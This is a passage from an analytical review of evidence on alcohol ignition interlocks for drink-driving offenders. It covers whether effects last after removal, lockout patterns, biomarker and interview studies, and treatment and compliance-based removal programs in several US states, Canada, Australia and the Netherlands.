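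| Illinois | Repeat | 12 months | 0.19 | 0.52 (0.41–0.65) |
| Quebec | First-time | 9 months | 0.20 | 1.37 (1.21–1.56) |
| Quebec | Repeat | 18 months | 0.34 | 1.93 (1.02–3.66) |
| West Virginia | First-time | 5 months | 0.23 | 0.70 (0.32–1.53) |
| West Virginia | Second-time | 18 months | 0.25 | 2.06 (1.63–2.60) |
| Alberta | First-time | 6 months | 0.05 | 0.91 (0.59–1.39) |
| Alberta | Second-time | 24 months | 0.11 | 0.96 (0.69–1.32) |
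| Colorado | Repeat | Twice the suspension period | 0.16 | 0.58 (p = .07) |

In Quebec and among West Virginia's second-time offenders, the former interlock drivers did clearly worse than the comparison group. This could be a rebound, but it could also be because some comparison drivers were still off the road when the interlock drivers were back in ordinary cars. In most of these studies, the comparison drivers had suspended licenses.

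Selection can also bias the ratio in the other direction. Colorado's program attracted fewer than 1% of offenders, and those who joined were older and richer than the comparison group. They might well have reoffended less than that group even without an interlock.

Elder and colleagues gave two reasons for thinking that selection explains little of the effect during the interlock period. One was that the only randomized trial at the time had produced a similar result. The second trial weakens this argument, since its ratio of 0.64 is much closer to 1 than most of the others. The comparison is not quite fair, because the trials counted everyone assigned to the program, while most other studies counted only drivers who installed the device. The other reason was that the interlock drivers' own offense rate rose sharply after removal. That argument still holds, because drivers who were simply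 safer people should have stayed safer once the device was gone.

The table also offers a rough test of whether longer restrictions produce more carry-over. In Alberta, second-time offenders had an interlock for two years and reoffended at almost the comparison rate afterward. In North Carolina, two years also left no visible effect, although the interval is very wide. The 18-month programs in Quebec and West Virginia had the worst later results. None of these studies used random assignment, and judges or agencies may give the longest periods to the riskiest drivers. Still, if a second year turned suppression into lasting change, these results would probably show some sign of it. The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving* lists the ideal length of an interlock program as an open research question.

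### New Mexico and Illinois

*Mandating Interlocks for Fully Revoked Offenders* (Roth, Voas and Marques, 2007), a more careful comparison than most, followed 437 repeat offenders in New Mexico who installed an interlock between July 1999 and December 2002. About 95% had no valid license at the time. Judges could order an interlock, but another state law banned second-time offenders from driving for a year, so most of these people were paying for a device in a car they could not legally drive.

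Roth and colleagues sorted all offenders into 16 categories by age, sex, breath-alcohol level at arrest and number of earlier convictions. They then selected 12,554 drivers without an interlock, matching the interlock group's proportions in each category. Over an average of 322 days, police rearrested 11 of the interlock drivers (2.5%) and 1,017 of the comparison drivers (8.1%). After adjustment, the interlock group's rearrest rate was 66% lower than the comparison group's.

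In the three years after removal, the ratio was 0.96, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.21. This interval is much narrower than the first Maryland trial's, so it is stronger evidence against a large carry-over, though a modest one of up to 24% remains possible. Because of the period with the device, the interlock group's rate over the full four years was still 22% lower, close to the 18% that an earlier California study had found.

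The weak point is again selection, since only about 2% of eligible offenders installed the device. Roth and colleagues take the nearly identical rates after removal as a sign that the two groups carried similar risks from the start. That inference is valid only if the interlock had no lasting effect, which is the point in question. If judges had picked the riskiest offenders, a real lasting effect could have lowered their rate to that of the comparison group and gone undetected. If the offenders who installed the device were instead unusually careful, it might have left them slightly more likely to drink and drive. Matching the groups on four characteristics reduces this problem but does not remove it.

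Elder and colleagues summarize a companion study of 1,461 first-time offenders in New Mexico. It found a ratio of 0.39 during the interlock period and 0.82 after it, though the later figure was not statistically significant. Over the whole period the ratio was 0.61, a 39% reduction.

This last number is probably the source of an error in campaign material. *Ignition Interlock Report 2016* (2016) states that offenders are 39% less likely to reoffend "even after the interlock is removed". But the New Mexico figure of 39% includes the months when drivers still had the device, and the reduction after removal was 18%. A more recent campaign brief from the American motorists' association AAA (2026) limits its claim of 70% fewer repeat offenses to the period when the device is installed.

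The Illinois results are harder to interpret because two accounts of the program conflict. Raub, Lucke and Wark (2003), in *Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices*, compared two groups of high-risk offenders who had lost their licenses and then received restricted driving permits. During the year with the device, drivers with an interlock were one-fifth as likely as the others to be arrested for drink-driving. After it was removed, according to the paper's abstract, their arrest rate rapidly returned to a level similar to the other group's. But Elder and colleagues, using a longer follow-up, give a relative risk of 0.52 for the two years after removal, which would be one of the largest lasting effects in the literature.

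The abstract and the review could both be right if the abstract describes the rate that drivers eventually reached and the review counts everyone arrested over the two years. Another problem with the 0.52 figure is that the comparison drivers received their permits between 1991 and 1994, before the interlock program began. Anything else that reduced drink-driving arrests in Illinois during the 1990s would therefore count as an effect of the interlock. I would not put much weight on this result in either direction.

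### Later evaluations in Australia and Canada

Most of the newer evidence for a lasting effect comes from Australia. *The effectiveness of alcohol interlocks in reducing repeat drink driving and improving road safety* (2022), by the New South Wales crime statistics bureau BOCSAR, evaluates the state's mandatory program, which began in February 2015. The program also includes consultations with a doctor and a requirement that drivers record no positive breath test in the last six months, so any lasting effect may not come from the device itself.

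The evaluation used a sharp cutoff in the law. First-time offenders with a blood-alcohol level of .15 or more had to receive an interlock order, while those just below did not. Drivers cannot control which side of .15 they fall on, so those just above and just below should be similar. The chance of starting the program was 63 percentage points higher just above the cutoff than just below it. BOCSAR estimated that starting the program reduced drink-driving offenses by 11 percentage points (86%) during the two-year interlock period and by 3.1 points in the two years afterward.

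The later reduction is less certain than the earlier one because it shrank and lost statistical significance when the analysis left out drivers very close to the cutoff. Both estimates are hard to reconcile with the raw figures in the same evaluation, in which only 3.3% of the comparison drivers reoffended during the interlock period and 0.75% in the two years after it. A program cannot prevent more offenses than drivers would otherwise have committed, so either the raw rates or the estimated reductions must be wrong.

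The new law also imposed a five-year ban on drivers who refused to install an interlock. Some of them would still have been banned after the standard interlock period ended. If they offended less for that reason, the method would wrongly attribute the reduction to drivers who had used an interlock.

BOCSAR's second analysis covered all eligible offenders, including the 44% who never started the program, and compared the change in offending after 2015 with the change among ineligible offenders. In the largest group, offending fell by 3.0 percentage points during the interlock period and by 2.8 points in the two years after it. That implies almost all of the reduction lasted, whereas the first analysis implies little more than a quarter did. The two analyses cover different drivers, but such a large disagreement is a reason to distrust both figures for the later period.

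Among repeat offenders with low alcohol readings, offending did not fall significantly during the one-year interlock period but fell by 3.0 points in the two years afterward. It seems unlikely that an interlock would reduce drink-driving only after its removal. The result more likely reflects how BOCSAR dated the periods. It assigned every driver the standard dates, and acknowledges that, because of late starts and extensions, some people still had an interlock during what it counted as the period after removal.

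In neighboring Victoria, VicRoads' *The Effect of Sanctions on Victorian Drink-Drivers* (2016) reported that the interlock's effect lasted after removal among first-time offenders with high alcohol levels, while repeat offenders returned to their earlier level of offending. According to BOCSAR's summary, the study found 18% less drink-driving after drivers got their ordinary licenses back. The study compared drivers before and after the program expanded in October 2006 with others whom the expansion did not cover.

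Victoria's split between first-time and repeat offenders has some support elsewhere. In Quebec, West Virginia, Alberta and New Mexico, which all have separate results for the two groups, the ratio after removal was lower among first-time offenders, though the differences in Alberta and New Mexico were small. One plausible reason is that repeat offenders are more often dependent on alcohol, which an interlock does not treat. But the second Maryland trial found a lasting effect among drivers who averaged more than three earlier violations, so a long record does not rule one out.

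Nova Scotia also reported less reoffending both while interlocks were installed and after they were removed. The evaluation compared 929 drivers who had an interlock with 326 who did not, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks*. The comparison is weak. The evaluation itself, *Nova Scotia Alcohol Ignition Interlock Program*, states that one control group had declined an interlock and the other had been charged before the program existed. Drivers who decline an interlock may already be less willing to separate drinking from driving, and that difference would remain after the other drivers had theirs removed.

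## What drivers learn while the interlock is fitted

Arrest records suggest that most of an interlock's effect ends with the restriction, but they reveal little about what drivers do while the device is fitted. The device's log, traces of alcohol in drivers' blood and hair, and interviews reveal more. They suggest that drivers learn to separate drinking from driving while the device is in the car, but don't drink much less than they did when it was installed.

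### Lockouts become rarer

Vanlaar and colleagues (2013) studied 7,433 offenders with interlocks. In the first three months, 54% had at least one lockout, compared with 22% in the last three months of a two-year term, according to *Mandating Treatment Based on Interlock Performance* by Voas, Tippetts and colleagues.

These figures count drivers, not lockouts, so someone with one failed test in three months counts the same as someone with fifty. They would also overstate learning if the riskiest drivers left the program early.

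An older study, *Behavioral monitoring of DUI offenders with the Alcohol Ignition Interlock Recorder*, avoids both problems. Marques, Voas and colleagues (1999) analyzed about 3 million breath tests from 1,309 drivers in Alberta, all of whom completed their required period on the interlock. Alberta's devices gave a warning from a blood alcohol level of .02 but blocked the engine only from .04. The share of tests that produced a warning or a failure roughly halved between the start and end of the required period, falling fastest early on.

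Warnings and failures were rare, ranging from a low of 0.32% of tests in January to a high of 0.55% in June. The average driver took about 2,300 tests, and at those rates would have had roughly 7 to 13 warnings or failures.

The failure rate declined with the percentage of the order completed, in the same general pattern for orders of 7, 12 and 18 months. This is odd if practice alone explains the decline, because drivers on long orders should then reach a given failure rate after about as many weeks as drivers on short ones. Longer orders usually went to more serious offenders, who may learn more slowly. Some drivers may also become more careful as the end date approaches.

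Program rules can encourage drivers to drive sober only while the interlock is fitted. *Interlock Data Utilization* (Taylor, Voas and colleagues, 2017), a federal study of nine states, notes that Washington requires only the final four months to be free of failed tests. A driver who stays sober at the wheel to meet that condition loses that reason when the device is removed.

### Adapting without drinking less

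A driver can avoid lockouts by drinking less, by driving less, or by scheduling the two so that they don't overlap. Most of the Alberta drivers kept driving about the same amount, although driving time fell by about 20% among those who had the device for a year or more.

To find out whether drivers were drinking less, Marques and colleagues later measured biomarkers, substances in the body that indicate past drinking. They took blood, hair and urine from 300 offenders in a Canadian interlock program at enrollment and again when the interlock was removed. The six markers included phosphatidylethanol (PEth), which appears in the blood only after drinking. The markers reflect drinking over periods from a few days to several months. Total consumption did not change while drivers had the interlock, according to *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*.

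A clean device log is therefore poor evidence of sobriety. *Detection of Phosphatidylethanol (PEth) in the Blood of Drivers* (2011) compared two ways of measuring PEth in interlock users. According to the review *Biomolecules and Biomarkers Used in Diagnosis of Alcohol Drinking*, the more sensitive method found PEth in 88.5% of samples and the other in 71.2%. Both methods detected drinking in some drivers who had never failed an interlock test. Drivers at high risk of failing averaged 1.45 micromoles of PEth per liter, compared with 0.61 for those at low risk, but levels varied widely within each group.

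If lockouts fall while the amounts of drinking and driving stay the same, the obvious explanation is that drivers are scheduling their drinking around their driving, but they could also be using another car after drinking. The steady driving time does not rule this out. Fewer than 1% of tests showed any alcohol, so a driver could move every one of those trips to another car with almost no effect on total driving.

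The biomarker study also enrolled drivers only after their arrest, by which time they may already have cut down on drinking.

### From before the arrest to after removal

Voas, Tippetts and colleagues, in *Changes in Alcohol Use and Drinking and Driving Outcomes From Before Arrest*, interviewed 153 convicted drivers in upstate New York around the time the interlock was installed, while it was in use and after it was removed. They used the Timeline Follow-back method, in which an interviewer helps a person reconstruct their drinking day by day. Many of the drivers were repeat offenders, and most drank heavily.

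The table combines the paper's results with details from a summary on Newswise, a press-release service. Each percentage is a change from the previous phase.

| Phase | Total drinking | Driving after drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks before arrest | About 2 drinks a day | Over the legal limit about 3 times a month |
| Arrest to installation (3–4 months on average) | −50% | −82% |
| With the interlock (6–12 months) | Little change | −58% (p = .05) |
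| After removal | Little change | +58% (p = .01) |

Readers can't multiply these percentages together, because some drivers lacked data for some phases and each comparison therefore covers a different subset of the 153. Starting from 100 drunk trips, multiplying would give 18 after the arrest, about 8 with the interlock and 12 after removal. Yet the paper describes drink-driving after removal as back at its level before installation, which would be 18. The ranking of the phases by amount of drink-driving is more reliable than the exact sizes of the changes.

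Most of the fall in drink-driving came before any driver had an interlock. The device then reduced drink-driving further, but that extra reduction disappeared when it was removed. Even then, drink-driving stayed below its pre-arrest level.

This is consistent with the biomarker results. The Canadian researchers found no fall in drinking between enrollment and removal, and the New York drivers reported almost none over the same stage. A study that began at installation would have missed the earlier halving of consumption. The common claim that interlock users don't drink less is therefore true only when their drinking is compared with what it was at installation.

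The fall after the arrest may be partly a statistical effect. People are more likely to be arrested during a spell of frequent drunk driving, so their behavior in the eight weeks before an arrest is probably worse than usual. Some improvement would follow even if the arrest taught them nothing. Drivers under court supervision also have reason to understate their drinking, and even more reason to understate their drunk driving.

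The larger problem is that the study had no comparison group without interlocks, so the New York results can't show whether the interlock had a lasting effect. If similar drivers who never had one would have drifted back to three drunk trips a month by the last interview, the lower rate after removal was a lasting benefit of the interlock. If they would have stayed at the level they reached soon after arrest, the interlock only suppressed some drink-driving for a few months.

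Voas and colleagues attribute the changes in the months between arrest and installation to drivers following the usual restrictions on driving after an arrest.

Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a more ambitious plan to follow 500 first-time offenders for six months before, during and after the interlock, using interviews, biological samples and official records. What drivers reported could have been checked against the samples and records. But every participant would have had an interlock, so the study could not have shown what drivers do without one either.

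| Evidence | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Device log | Attempts to start the equipped car after drinking | Other cars, and drinking that doesn't lead to an attempt |
| Biomarkers | Total drinking, whatever the driver reports | Whether the person drove, and changes before the first sample |
| Interviews | Drinking and drink-driving before, during and after the interlock | Anything drivers forget or conceal |

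### What the learning consists of

Some of what drivers learn is how to pass the test. For example, mouthwash can cause a failure, but the alcohol evaporates from the mouth within 5 to 10 minutes. Some states give users a grace period at the start to get used to the device. This learning could explain part of the steep early drop in lockouts, and it is of no use once the device is removed.

Drivers also seem to learn to separate drinking from driving. In *The impact of interlock installation on driving behavior and drinking behavior*, Nochajski, Manning and colleagues surveyed 166 interlock users about the periods before installation and while the device was fitted. They concluded that users somewhat adjust how, how much and where they drink. This could be consistent with the finding that total drinking stays the same, since someone might have two fewer drinks at a bar and two more at home.

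The New York interviews are some evidence that drivers did not just switch cars. Their reported drink-driving fell when the interlock was installed, which should not have happened if they had moved all their drunk trips to another vehicle. The drivers may not have answered honestly, though, and the fall could also have come from the interlock blocking attempts they were still making. The lockout trend suggests that attempts fell too, but it comes from different drivers.

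Whatever the New York drivers learned did not keep drink-driving at the lower level after the interlocks were removed. One explanation is that a driver who plans badly with an interlock is immediately stranded, while the same mistake without one usually has no consequence. Drivers may therefore stop planning their evenings even though they still know how.

Drivers show little sign of learning to drink less from the interlock itself. The New York drivers made their large cut in drinking before installation, probably in response to the arrest and what followed it. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the effect on offending fades because drivers can adjust to the interlock without dealing with the drinking problem behind their conviction. They acknowledge that researchers understand little about how drivers adjust.

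### Lockouts as a predictor of later offenses

The interlock's log contains far more information about a driver than an arrest record does. Someone who tries to drive drunk once a week will have 52 failed tests in the log after a year, but without an interlock that person would probably not be arrested in that time.

In *The alcohol interlock*, Marques, Tippetts and Voas used the logs of about 2,200 drivers in Alberta and 8,000 in Quebec to predict offenses after the interlock was removed. Elevated breath tests were a better predictor than earlier drink-driving offenses, which are usually the strongest indicator of risk. This ranking is based on p-values (below .0001 for elevated tests and below .006 for earlier offenses), which indicate the strength of the evidence that a link exists, not the size of the link. But the log has a clear practical advantage with first-time offenders, who have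 no earlier offenses to count.

In Florida, too, researchers divided 19,959 first-time offenders into five groups by how many lockouts they had during a six-month order, and the groups with more lockouts reoffended more in the following years. In a related comparison, drivers who finished on time reoffended at a rate of about 2% a year, compared with 4% for those whose orders the state had extended after three or more violations.

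At those rates, about 10% of the drivers who finished on time and 18% of the extended group would reoffend within five years. The extended group, identified from the log, has twice the risk, but about four in five of its members would still have no new offense on record. Many of them may drive drunk without being caught, so the lack of a new offense does not mean they were wrongly classed as higher risk.

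The log also provides information that a driver's record does not. In their Florida study, Voas and colleagues reduced the data on 27,736 repeat offenders to two scores, one summarizing earlier offenses, alcohol level at arrest, length of the order and local arrest rates, and the other summarizing behavior on the interlock. The correlation between the scores was only 0.13, so they shared less than 2% of their variation.

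Among 1,446 of these drivers, the score based on earlier offenses significantly predicted reoffending, while the interlock score was only borderline significant. All 1,446 had at least one violation, which Florida defines as two lockouts within four hours. The log may therefore be more useful for identifying drivers who have trouble with the interlock than for ranking those drivers by risk.

Some states use these records to extend an order, and a few to require treatment. But a link between lockouts and later offenses does not prove that learning to avoid lockouts makes a driver safer, because drivers with few lockouts may have been low-risk from the start. In Alberta, differences between drivers explained more than twice as much of the variation in failed tests as changes in the same drivers over time. A better test would compare drivers who began with the same number of lockouts to see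 whether those who improved most reoffended least.

### Why morning lockouts matter

In Alberta, tests were most likely to fail at around 2 a.m., but the largest number of failures came between 7 and 8 a.m. This is partly because many people first start their cars at that time. That cannot be the whole explanation, since in later data from Alberta and Quebec, failures also peaked between 7 and 9 a.m. on weekdays, although most attempts to start a car came much later in the day.

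Marques and colleagues considered four causes in the 1999 study: mouthwash, food, a drink in the morning, and alcohol left over from the night before. They thought the last was most likely. Food is a poor explanation because people eat all day, and mouthwash affects the test only for a few minutes.

The average arrested drunk driver has a blood-alcohol level of .17. If that person stops drinking at midnight and clears .015 an hour, a typical rate, the level will still be about .065 at 7 a.m. It will fall below Alberta's lockout level of .04 at about 8:40 and below .02 at about 10.

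These lockouts surprised and annoyed some drivers, who assumed that the device was faulty. They learned from it that they were still over the limit after a night's sleep. A driver who understands this and keeps failing in the morning probably has a more serious problem. Someone who drinks this much also has too little time to sober up between the last drink and the drive to work, and so has to drink less, stop earlier or leave the car at home.

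Marques, Voas and Tippetts (2003), in *Behavioral measures of drinking*, found that elevated tests between 7 and 9 a.m. were especially strong predictors of a repeat conviction two years later. In *The alcohol interlock*, the link remained after the researchers accounted for earlier offenses and the driver's overall rate of elevated tests. If two drivers have the same record and the same number of failed tests, the one who fails in the morning is therefore more likely to reoffend once the device is removed.

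## Treatment, monitoring and earned removal

An interlock alone usually has little effect on drink-driving after it is removed, so some programs add treatment for alcohol problems, closer monitoring with penalties, or a rule that drivers must earn removal with a clean record. Only treatment has direct evidence of fewer offenses after removal, and most of that evidence comes from one non-randomized Florida study.

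### Treatment triggered by lockouts

Since October 2008, Florida has ordered interlock drivers into treatment if they repeatedly fail the breath test. A violation consists of two lockouts, both above .05, and the second is required so that using mouthwash doesn't count as a violation. Most of the evaluation by Voas and colleagues puts the threshold for treatment at three violations, though one passage puts it at four.

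A driver who reaches the trigger receives a letter from the licensing agency with a list of state-certified counselors and programs. A counselor assesses the driver and draws up a plan of individual or group therapy, which usually takes 8 to 12 weeks. A driver who doesn't comply loses the interlock permit and returns to revoked status. The others keep the interlock until the therapist certifies that they have completed the plan, even if the original order has run out.

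This approach selects people for treatment based on their behavior rather than what they tell an assessor, and gives them a strong reason to finish it.

### The Florida results

Voas and colleagues studied only repeat offenders. Florida had changed its interlock rules for first offenders at the same time, so first offenders entering the program were no longer comparable with earlier ones.

Between October 2008 and the end of 2012, 27,736 repeat offenders installed an interlock. Of these, 13,458 finished the program and then drove without the device for at least a year. Of those, 879 had three or more violations, and the researchers could confirm a treatment order for 640. They are the treated group, although "treated" means only that the state ordered them to attend treatment.

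The comparison group came from 4,642 drivers who had finished the program with one or two violations. The researchers chose 806 of them to match the treated drivers on earlier record, behavior on the interlock and total time with the device.

In the one to four years after removal, the treated group's hazard of a new offense was 32% lower than the comparison group's (interval 9% to 49%). The treated drivers committed 88 offenses in 1,658 driver-years, or about 5.3 per 100 drivers a year. Without treatment they would have committed about 129, so the estimated saving is 41 offenses. (The paper gives the expected number as 133, which doesn't fit its other figures.)

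The reduction was about 40% among drivers with two earlier offenses and 35% among those with more. The paper also suggests that treatment worked less well for drivers under 25, but its evidence is that young drivers reoffended more often overall, which does not show how much treatment helped them.

Treatment cost about $300 per person, or $192,000 in total. The researchers estimated the benefits using Florida's statewide ratio of about 3 alcohol-related crashes to every 10 drink-driving arrests. On that basis, treatment prevented about 13 crashes and 9 injuries. At $64,125 per crash, the net benefit was about $630,000, with an interval from a loss of $14,000 to a gain of $1.5 million.

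The program would pay for itself by preventing three crashes, so it is probably good value if the effect is real. But the researchers had no crash records for these drivers, and the interval doesn't account for uncertainty in the ratio of crashes to arrests, so the true uncertainty is wider.

### Could selection explain the Florida results?

Every treated driver had at least three violations and no comparison driver had more than two. This difference should make treatment look less effective, since drivers with more lockouts tend to reoffend more.

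The difference in earlier offenses is more of a concern. In the comparison group, 58% of drivers had at least three, compared with 45% in the treated group. A driver's earlier record also predicted reoffending about five times as strongly as behavior on the interlock did. The analysis adjusts for this record, but any remaining difference in risk would probably make treatment look more effective than it was.

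The most serious problem is that the study counted only drivers who had finished the interlock program. Drivers ordered into treatment could finish only if a therapist certified them. Those who refused or dropped out lost their permits and probably never entered the analysis. An intent-to-treat analysis would have kept these drivers in the treated group, though Voas and colleagues use that term for their study.

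Excluding drivers who dropped out of treatment could make it look much more effective than it was. In a Dutch interlock program, described below, dropouts reoffended 3.2 times as often as drivers who finished. If the same was true of treatment in Florida, and 21% of the drivers ordered to attend dropped out, excluding them would lower the group's reoffense rate by 32% even if the treatment did nothing. The paper does not report how many dropped out. Some potential comparison drivers also failed to finish the interlock program, so only the additional losses caused by the treatment requirement would create this bias.

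The researchers tested for selection bias using a Heckman analysis and found none that was significant. The interval around the estimate ran from 0.48 to 3.79, so the test could easily have missed a bias large enough to matter.

The researchers left out another 239 drivers with three or more violations because they could not confirm that the state had ordered these drivers into treatment. Some of the 239 may have received treatment, but they would still have made a useful second comparison group, because comparing them with the 640 would have removed the difference in violations.

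The study also had no records from treatment providers or the courts, so it is unknown how many sessions the treated drivers attended, what kind of therapy they received, or whether comparison drivers were in court-ordered treatment. All Florida offenders had to enter any required education or treatment before getting a license back. The study therefore compares additional treatment with the usual requirements. If some comparison drivers were getting effective help elsewhere, the benefit of treatment could be larger than 32%.

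Delayed removal also complicates the comparison. Matching drivers on total time with the device only partly corrects for this, because a driver for whom the state delays removal after failed tests may react differently from one who had a longer order from the start. The 32% therefore measures the effect of a package that includes therapy, delayed removal and the threat of losing the license. Some of the later reduction could be due to specific deterrence.

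Because both groups had interlocks, the study also can't show whether treatment worked better with the device than it would have without it. Nor can the interlock's carry-over share be calculated from these results, since that would require a comparison group with no restraint.

Even if the whole effect is real, the program reached few people. The 640 treated drivers were 2.3% of the repeat offenders who installed an interlock. Voas and colleagues suggest several broader triggers:

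| Possible trigger | Share of interlock drivers who would meet it |
|---|---|
| Six or more lockouts | 14.5% |
| Any reading of .15 or above | 9.5% |
| Four or more morning lockouts | 6.4% |

A broader trigger would reach more drivers with drinking problems, but also more who would not have reoffended anyway, so the benefit per person treated might be smaller.

### Counseling and closer monitoring

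Florida's counselors could see the violation reports, but therapy did not focus on them. In the Alberta study by Marques and colleagues, some drivers received counseling about the interlock itself, in which staff explained how the device worked and how to avoid lockouts. Voas and colleagues report that these drivers had significantly fewer lockouts than those in the standard program.

The lockout count can't show whether these drivers had learned to plan a ride home or had only become better at passing the test.

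Zador and colleagues (2011) tested closer monitoring in a randomized trial of 2,168 repeat offenders in Maryland. The state's licensing agency monitored one group as usual, while staff from a research company watched the other group's interlock data more closely. The closely monitored drivers received supportive messages when they did well and additional penalties when they broke the rules.

The researchers measured compliance from the interlock logs. For every 1,000 engine starts, they counted failed first tests, failed or refused tests on the road, disconnections of the device and starts without a test. The closely monitored drivers complied better. Because the trial used random assignment, its evidence for close monitoring is stronger than the Florida study's evidence for treatment. But the trial measured compliance while the interlock was in the car, not offending after it was removed.

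Compliance can also improve without any fall in drink-driving, for example if drivers switch to another car. The trial also combined encouragement with penalties, so we can't tell which of them worked.

Even a real improvement during the restriction may not last. A penalty can reduce lockouts without treating the drinking problem behind them, and Kelman's theory would predict that people return to their earlier behavior once the monitoring ends.

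Of the two earlier Maryland trials, only the second found a lasting effect, and its enforcement was weak, so they don't suggest that close supervision is necessary for a lasting effect either. But their results may differ by chance, so this is only weak evidence against monitoring.

### Compliance-based removal

Under compliance-based removal, when the restraint ends depends on the driver's behavior. In Arizona, interlock manufacturers report violations to the state every day. Tampering or failing to comply can add 6 to 12 months to the order, according to the state transportation department's page *Do you monitor the interlock?* Verified access to AI models similarly requires users to meet a condition before a provider relaxes its limits.

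The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state highway safety offices, counted 33 states and Washington, D.C., with a mandatory or discretionary rule of this kind in 2023. Depending on the state, violations include missing a service appointment, covering the device's camera, asking someone else to blow into it, and driving a car without an interlock.

The rule can reduce offending even if no driver changes. Suppose a state removes the device after four consecutive months without a violation. A driver with a 5% chance of a violation each month would need 4.6 months on average to have it removed, while a driver with a 50% chance would need 30. Keeping the device on the riskier driver for much longer is useful, but the reduction in offending is still suppression, not carry-over.

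The effect could last after the interlock is removed if drivers practice separating drinking from driving to earn its removal, and then keep doing it. It could also last if some drivers get help for their drinking because they cannot otherwise meet the condition for removal. Both are plausible, but *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* describes the practical benefit of extending time on the interlock as "yet to be demonstrated".

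That review also explains why the benefit is hard to measure. The state extends orders for drivers with many lockouts, who would be more likely to reoffend even if the extension helped them. Simply comparing them with drivers who finished on time could make a useful rule look harmful. A fairer study might compare drivers who narrowly triggered an extension with drivers who narrowly avoided one.

GHSA's *Impact of Compliance-Based Removal Laws on Alcohol-Impaired Driving Recidivism* (2023) compared whole states. Consumer Safety Technology and the interlock company Intoxalock funded the study. Interlock suppliers have an interest in such laws because they earn more when drivers keep the device longer.

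The researchers used records from 2016 to 2019 for two states with compliance-based removal laws and two without. They chose these four because each could supply usable data in time. The early-removal column below covers single-offense drivers whose records included both installation and removal dates.

| State | Compliance-based removal law | New offense after installation | New offense or late removal | Devices removed early |
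|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Yes | 1.7% | 11.5% | 1% |
| Washington | Yes | 3.7% | 63.1% | 47% |
| Arkansas | No | 5.6% | 41.6% | 1% |
| Iowa | No | 6.0% | 48.0% | 77% |

On the main measure, the two states with the laws had the lowest reoffense rates. With only four states, this is weak evidence, because those two would have the lowest rates one time in six even if the laws had no effect. The rates in Tennessee and Washington also differ by a larger factor than those in Washington and Arkansas, so other differences between states clearly affect the rates.

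The main measure also counts offenses from the date the device is installed, not the date it is removed. If the laws keep devices in cars for longer, they could lower this count without reducing offenses after removal. GHSA therefore provides no evidence of carry-over, even if its figures are right.

The figures are questionable. Only 28% to 44% of offenders in each state had a valid installation record, and the researchers could not tell whether the rest had failed to install a device or the data were missing. Nearly half of the Washington devices in the table were removed early, which a compliance-based law should usually prevent, so either the dates are unreliable or the state was not enforcing the rule.

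The second measure counts a late removal as recidivism, on the assumption that it signals a violation. That makes little sense here, since these laws are supposed to extend the order. Drivers may also be late because they can't get an appointment. GHSA advises readers to give this measure less weight and describes the whole study as a first step. The advice is reasonable, but the first measure is too weak to show that the laws work.

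### The Dutch program

The Netherlands combined an interlock with a compulsory course. Blom, Blokdijk and Weijters (2019) evaluated the program in *Recidive na maatregelen rijvaardigheid en geschiktheid* for WODC, the Dutch justice ministry's research center. From December 2011, the licensing agency could order drivers into the program for at least two years. Most experienced drivers qualified with a blood-alcohol level between .13 and .18 percent, and new drivers from .10 percent. They had to attend three half-day motivation sessions in the first six months and paid about €4,000 in total. In March 2015, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, barred the agency from ordering more drivers into the program.

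Of the 5,384 drivers who started the program between 2012 and 2014, 0.9% had a new drink-driving case during the first two years. Among those the researchers could follow for two years afterward, the figure was 3.5%.

To estimate the program's effect, Blom and colleagues compared 1,676 drivers who offended in 2013 and started the program with 907 drivers caught in 2015 who did not. The comparison drivers' offenses would have qualified them, but the police had failed to report them to the licensing agency. In the two years studied, 3.2% of participants and 9.9% of comparison drivers had a new drink-driving case. After adjustment for differences such as criminal record, the estimated rates were 4% and 8%.

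The police's failure to report some drivers is useful because the drivers did not choose it. If the failures were random, they would work much like a lottery. Blom and colleagues found no sign that reporting varied by region, but the two groups were clearly different:

| | Participants | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 38.6 | 34.4 |
| Earlier criminal cases | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Earlier drink-driving cases | 0.6 | 1.2 |

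Adjusting for the measured differences moved the odds ratio from 0.30 to 0.42 (interval 0.29 to 0.62), where 1 means no effect. Since these differences explained part of the gap, others that the researchers could not measure may explain more.

Participants had also selected themselves to some extent. In 2012–2014, the agency cancelled the program for 3,253 drivers before they started, most often because they had not paid or had not begun within seven months. Of these drivers, 6.5% had a new drink-driving case within two years. Combining them with the 5,384 who started gives a rate of about 4.6% for everyone ordered into the program. That is still less than half the comparison group's unadjusted 9.9%, so excluding these drivers explains only part of the gap.

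But the drivers who never started the program are also a reason to doubt the comparison group, because they reoffended less than the comparison drivers despite having no interlock under the program. They may have driven less because their licenses were invalid. Or the drivers whom the police failed to report may have been riskier from the beginning, which would exaggerate the program's benefit.

Timing is also a problem, because the two-year count began at the offense for the comparison drivers but at the end of the program, at least two years later, for the participants. Offending can fall a great deal over such a period without an interlock, as it did among the control drivers in the first Maryland trial. A similar decline among Dutch drivers would make the program look effective even if it had no lasting effect.

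Driving bans bias the comparison in the other direction. About two-thirds of each group received a temporary ban from a court or prosecutor. The comparison drivers' bans probably fell within the two years studied and reduced their opportunity to offend, whereas most participants' bans would have ended before the count began. It is unclear which bias is larger.

The evaluation also can't separate the effect of the interlock from that of the course. After a longer Dutch course for drink-drivers, which didn't include an interlock, the adjusted reoffense rate was 7%, compared with 9% in that course's comparison group. If that result is sound, the motivation sessions may account for some of the interlock program's lasting effect. But if unreported drivers are riskier to begin with, both programs would look more effective than they are.

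The researchers write that the program "appears to contribute" to preventing reoffending after removal, which is fair. Other organizations have made stronger claims. In *Dutch study confirms effectiveness of alcohol interlock programmes* (2020), the European Transport Safety Council called the program twice as effective as other sanctions. PACTS, a British parliamentary advisory council on transport safety, states in *Locking Out The Drink Driver* (2021) that interlock programs with rehabilitation reduce reoffending both during use and after removal. The Dutch and Florida results make that claim plausible, but neither study is strong enough to establish it.

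Selection is an even larger problem in Nova Scotia, where some comparison drivers had declined an interlock, and in Sweden, where participants are volunteers and some must prove their sobriety before joining. A fair comparison group for the Swedish program would be volunteers who met the same conditions but did not get a device.

### How strong is the case for treatment?

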